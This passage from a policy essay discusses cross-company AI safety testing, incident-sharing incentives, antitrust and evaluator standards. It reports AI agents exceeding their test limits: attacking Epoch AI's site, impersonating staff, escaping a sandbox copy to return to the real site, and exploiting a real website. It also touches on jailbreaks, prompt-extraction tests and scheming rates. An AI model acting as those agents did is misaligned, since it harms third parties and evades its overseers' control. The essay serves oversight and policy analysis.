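In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

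Some of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model obeys the hidden instructions a business gives it when a user wants something else. In one, OpenAI put a password in the hidden instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled out the password. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores. When users tried to talk the models out of their instructions over a longer conversation, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than the other OpenAI models.

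The Claude models were generally worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming overall.

Anthropic used simulated scenarios to test for misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model seemed seriously misaligned. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reports that o3 was better aligned than Opus 4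 on most measures.

Anthropic's finding that a competitor's model ranked above its own is fairly credible, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to report it. OpenAI likewise reported that Claude had beaten its models on some tests. The exercise shows that two rivals can test each other's models and publish results they might not like. Publication harmed OpenAI less than it might have, though, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time it published the findings in late August.

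### Why the scores were hard to compare

OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions and said it was not aiming for exact comparisons. It tested Claude through the public interface that customers use, but it knew its own models much better, and a company can usually choose suitable settings for a model it knows well.

OpenAI's results for Claude depended on the test settings. OpenAI normally let Claude reason before answering, but sometimes switched this off. With reasoning on, Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests, and the Claude models did worse on one jailbreak test. So there was no single score for how well Claude resists jailbreaks or avoids scheming. OpenAI also left out some tests because it and Anthropic structure some of their hidden instructions differently.

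Another problem was that OpenAI had designed some of the attacks for its own models. For the longer conversations, people had searched for prompts that made particular models break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed those prompts to Claude word for word. Claude probably did well partly because nobody had looked for its weaknesses. If Anthropic had written the attacks, the ranking might have been different.

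Grading was difficult too. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. Even with an accurate grader, evaluators need a rule for scoring refusals. Suppose Model A refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 12 right and 18 wrong, while Model B refuses 10 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. Model B gives more correct answers but also more false ones. Which model is better depends on the use, since a false answer matters more to someone choosing a drug dose than to someone preparing for a quiz.

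A neutral tester could solve much of this by writing new attacks, fixing the settings in advance and publishing the grading rules. OpenAI concluded that more standardised testing software would help, and that government institutes and other independent evaluators were well placed to provide it.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, lets companies exchange information privately. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

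The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members can share under the agreement. The first two are weaknesses in their models, such as a new jailbreak, and threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", including abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon or let a model act on its own. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks.

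Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum probably does some good. If one company learns that a certain prompt defeats its safeguards, others can test it before an attacker does. But sharing is voluntary, and the Forum worked out its scope with the companies' lawyers. A commenter who otherwise welcomed the Forum pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone enforces it.

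The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* distinguishes sharing information from reporting incidents. It describes reporting as something a company does after an incident, within a fixed period and usually to an authority. A member could therefore warn the others about a weakness without saying whether it had caused an incident. That may make companies more willing to share, but it doesn't help anyone count incidents.

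### A shared benchmark and a shared questionnaire

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring how fast computers run AI models, has come closest to a common safety test. It developed its AILuminate benchmark with universities, civil society groups and companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and released it in December 2024. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of harm, such as helping with violent crime or encouraging suicide. MLCommons keeps about half of the 24,000 prompts secret so that companies can't train their models to pass.

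A model's grade depends on how often it gives unsafe answers compared with a reference system. To be graded "good", its rate of unsafe answers must be between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate. If the reference system answered 2% of prompts unsafely, a model with a rate between 1% and 3% would be "good" and one below 1% would be "very good". For the top grade, "excellent", the rate must be below 0.1% regardless of the reference rate.

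Every model gets the same prompts and the same grader, so the results are much easier to compare than those of OpenAI and Anthropic's exercise. But the first version tested only a chatbot's answers to single prompts, so it could not have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face. Companies seem to find it easier to agree on tests for familiar harms, perhaps because they already know roughly how their models will do.

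The G7, a group of large advanced economies, instead asked companies the same questions about their practices. Its Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system based on the code. Companies describe how they identify risks, handle incidents and protect their models, and the OECD publishes the answers online. The 20 organisations in the first round included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

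The questionnaire makes it easy to find what different companies say on the same subject, but the companies answer mostly in free text. If one company writes that it investigates "significant" incidents and another that it investigates "all relevant" ones, readers can't tell which investigates more. The questionnaire would be more useful if it also asked for a few numbers, such as how many incidents each company investigated and how long it took to detect them.

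### The White House accord

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The other two, Nvidia and xAI, are not members, and Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign the accord.

Duball describes the accord's four points in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, to undergo outside assessments, and to have an independent board committee review internal reports on the company's controls.

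The 2026 accord's promise of outside assessments had a partial precedent in 2023, when the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including internal and external testing before release and sharing information about risks. The lists in Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) include every signatory of the accord except xAI. The accord goes further by covering companies' internal controls as well as their products.

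Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". The White House announced no penalties. It is hard to see how the companies would police each other, because Anthropic, for example, has no right to inspect OpenAI's records and would usually learn of a breach only if OpenAI or an auditor disclosed it.

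A company that breaks its promise could still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that advertised outside audits it never had. Duball notes, however, that Trump left the FTC out when listing agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. The promises are also so general that companies can keep them in very different ways, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with their outside assessors.

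Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. That seems fair, provided the companies go on to specify what an auditor must see and what counts as a failure.

### The five parts of a common standard

A useful incident standard would need to define an incident, provide a severity scale, and set rules for keeping evidence, giving auditors access and publishing their findings. Companies agree much more on some of these than on others.

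OpenAI and Anthropic still count different things as incidents. But they may be able to agree, because companies could use the federal definition of a control incident for their counts and keep their own broader categories for everything else.

There is still no common scale for the severity of incidents, so two companies could publish the same number in a year even if one company's incidents were much more severe.

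Evidence retention gets little attention, and it isn't among the accord's four points as Duball describes them. A standard could require companies to keep agents' transcripts, network logs and the exact model version for two years. Keeping customers' conversations that long would raise privacy concerns, so companies might begin with records from internal tests, where many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

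Companies have come closest to agreement on auditor access, at least in principle. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomes frontier companies' commitments to give outsiders access similar to that of employees, but warns that the result depends on the details. Apollo proposes that auditors try to verify or disprove a company's specific safety claims. If every company had to make the same claim, for example that it monitors all the agents its staff use, auditors could compare their findings across companies. The lack of such standardised claims, which Cotra raises as an objection, is a reason for companies to agree on some.

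Most leading developers publish a report with each major model, but they choose what goes in it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a single standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. These reports were among the most detailed available, but they differed enough in what they included that a reader comparing the models' risks would often have been missing a detail about at least one of them.

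The companies agree most on giving auditors access and least on what auditors should count. Even with excellent access to two companies, an auditor could not tell which had more serious incidents unless both used the same definition and scale.

### Why a company might stay silent

A company that discloses an incident can look less safe than a competitor that had the same incident and said nothing. But both would benefit if each could learn from the other's failures.

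Suppose Company A and Company B have each had one incident. A company gains 4 points from reading the other's report, because it can avoid the same failure. It loses 3 points by publishing its own report if its competitor doesn't publish, and 2 if both publish, because neither then looks worse than the other.

| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 4 |
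| **A stays silent** | A gets 4, B gets −3 | Both get 0 |

If B publishes, A gets 4 by staying silent and 2 by publishing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and −3 by publishing. A therefore does better by staying silent in both cases. B has the same incentives, so both stay silent and get nothing, although they would get 2 each if both published. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

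The result depends on how much companies can learn from each other. If a competitor's report were worth only 1 point, an agreement to publish would leave both companies a point worse off, though it might still help the public.

There is good evidence that AI companies have some failures in common. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, built a simulated target for its tests and gave it an invented company name that turned out to match a real website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the test environment had internet access, and in a handful of cases models tried to get into the real site. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's models exploited the site during a test on 29 July 2026, and that Irregular had told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs in the same environment. A quick warning from the first lab to notice the problem could have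 helped all of them.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to be honest. Suppose A and B face the same choice every year, each expects a 90% chance that the arrangement will last another year, and both stop sharing permanently if one catches the other hiding an incident. A company that hides an incident gains 2 extra points now. If it is caught, it loses 2 points in every later year, or 18 points on average (2 × 0.9 / 0.1). Hiding is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 11%.

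If a company reports no incidents, its competitors may have no way to tell whether it had none or didn't disclose them. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' takeover of a German website for months before the public did.

Companies lose less by disclosing incidents privately than publicly. If a company loses half a point by telling only other Forum members, both companies get 3.5 when both share, and a company gains only half a point by hiding an incident. This may explain why companies agreed to private sharing before they agreed to a public standard. But customers, regulators and researchers learn nothing from private sharing.

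A company also has more reason to publish if it expects someone else to reveal the incident. Suppose a company loses 10 points if it stays silent and is then exposed. Publishing is then better whatever the competitor does, as long as the chance of exposure is above 30%. Auditors, whistleblowers and the owners of hacked websites can all raise that chance.

### Whether an agreement would break antitrust law

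American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering whether the companies had good reasons. They usually treat agreements on product standards more leniently and weigh the benefits against any harm to competition.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need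 to wait for one.

The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Competitors who say similar things in public haven't necessarily made one, though their statements can be evidence of it. An agreement to slow down could look a lot like an agreement to limit output, even if the companies made it for safety.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption is risky because companies could use safety as an excuse to avoid competition. Guidance has worked in cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the FTC announced in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

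However, guidance doesn't stop private lawsuits, and customers brought the September case. A company that loses such a case may have to pay three times the damage it caused. Congress could take a middle course, as it did in 2004 when it limited damages for standards organisations that notify the government of their work. That law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so an AI version would need to cover them too.

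Agreeing on what counts as an incident should raise much less antitrust concern than agreeing to slow AI development. A shared definition doesn't limit what a company can sell, what it charges or how fast it develops new models. It could help competition, because customers could compare companies' safety records more easily.

The risk would increase if the companies attached consequences to the definition. If they all agreed to delay their next model after a control incident, they would be agreeing to limit output. Detailed incident reports could also reveal unreleased models or launch dates, which competitors might use to coordinate. Companies could reduce this risk by sending sensitive details to a government agency or an independent body, which would pass on only the technical lesson.

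Companies can also use a definition to exclude a competitor. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) was a US Supreme Court case about a safety code for boilers. An executive at one manufacturer had helped write an official-looking letter suggesting that a rival's safety device did not comply, and the manufacturer's sales staff used it to discourage customers. The court held the standards organisation liable. In AI, large companies could write a definition that made downloadable models look unsafe, or require monitoring that small developers couldn't afford.

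Secrecy makes exclusion more likely, because a developer can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know the criteria. In August 2026 the White House worked with leading companies on a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details only to selected companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy.

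The safest course would probably be for each company to adopt the federal definition separately. The government has already published it, so companies can use it without making an agreement with competitors.

### Minimum standards for evaluators

Evaluators need common standards too, or companies could shop around for a lenient evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025 and an open letter on embedded assessors in September 2026. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that frontier companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that payment must never depend on the findings. It also states that evaluators should control what they publish and disclose the terms of their access.

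Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has serious gaps. Its employment check misses evaluators who recently worked for the company or have a pending job offer from it, and it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also can't remove the pressure on an evaluator who hopes the company will invite them back. The employment and disclosure gaps would be fairly easy to close, for example with a waiting period.

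Evaluators can also cause incidents. Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, describes three events in October 2026 in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, an evaluation company called Trajectory Labs had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Epoch was not part of the test, but the agents searched its website for benchmark answers that didn't exist, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. They did not reach any private data.

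Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the website, but they recognised it as a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back to it. They did this twice. Trajectory also had a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

Epoch responded by proposing three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. The standards are modest, and each addresses something that went wrong. If Trajectory had asked Epoch first, Epoch could have refused or provided a safe copy. Better monitoring could have stopped the agents before they returned to the site. A full report lets other evaluators avoid the same mistakes.

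Consent wouldn't have prevented Irregular's incident, because its engineers didn't know that the website existed. Evaluators also need technical limits that stop agents from reaching anything outside the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute had its own incident, in which agents acted against real people during a hacking test. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most of its work about two months after reporting the incident. The UK's national cybersecurity agency helped the institute, but a small private evaluator might not get such help.

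Nothing yet requires evaluators to follow Epoch's proposal. Neely argues that Epoch and Trajectory were open about the incident because each knew the other would publish, and that this was more effective than any law. The payoff example partly supports him, because silence is a bad choice when exposure is likely. But Epoch noticed the agents on its website, and many victims would not notice such agents. AI developers could make the standards binding by writing them into their contracts with evaluators, and each could do so without asking its competitors.
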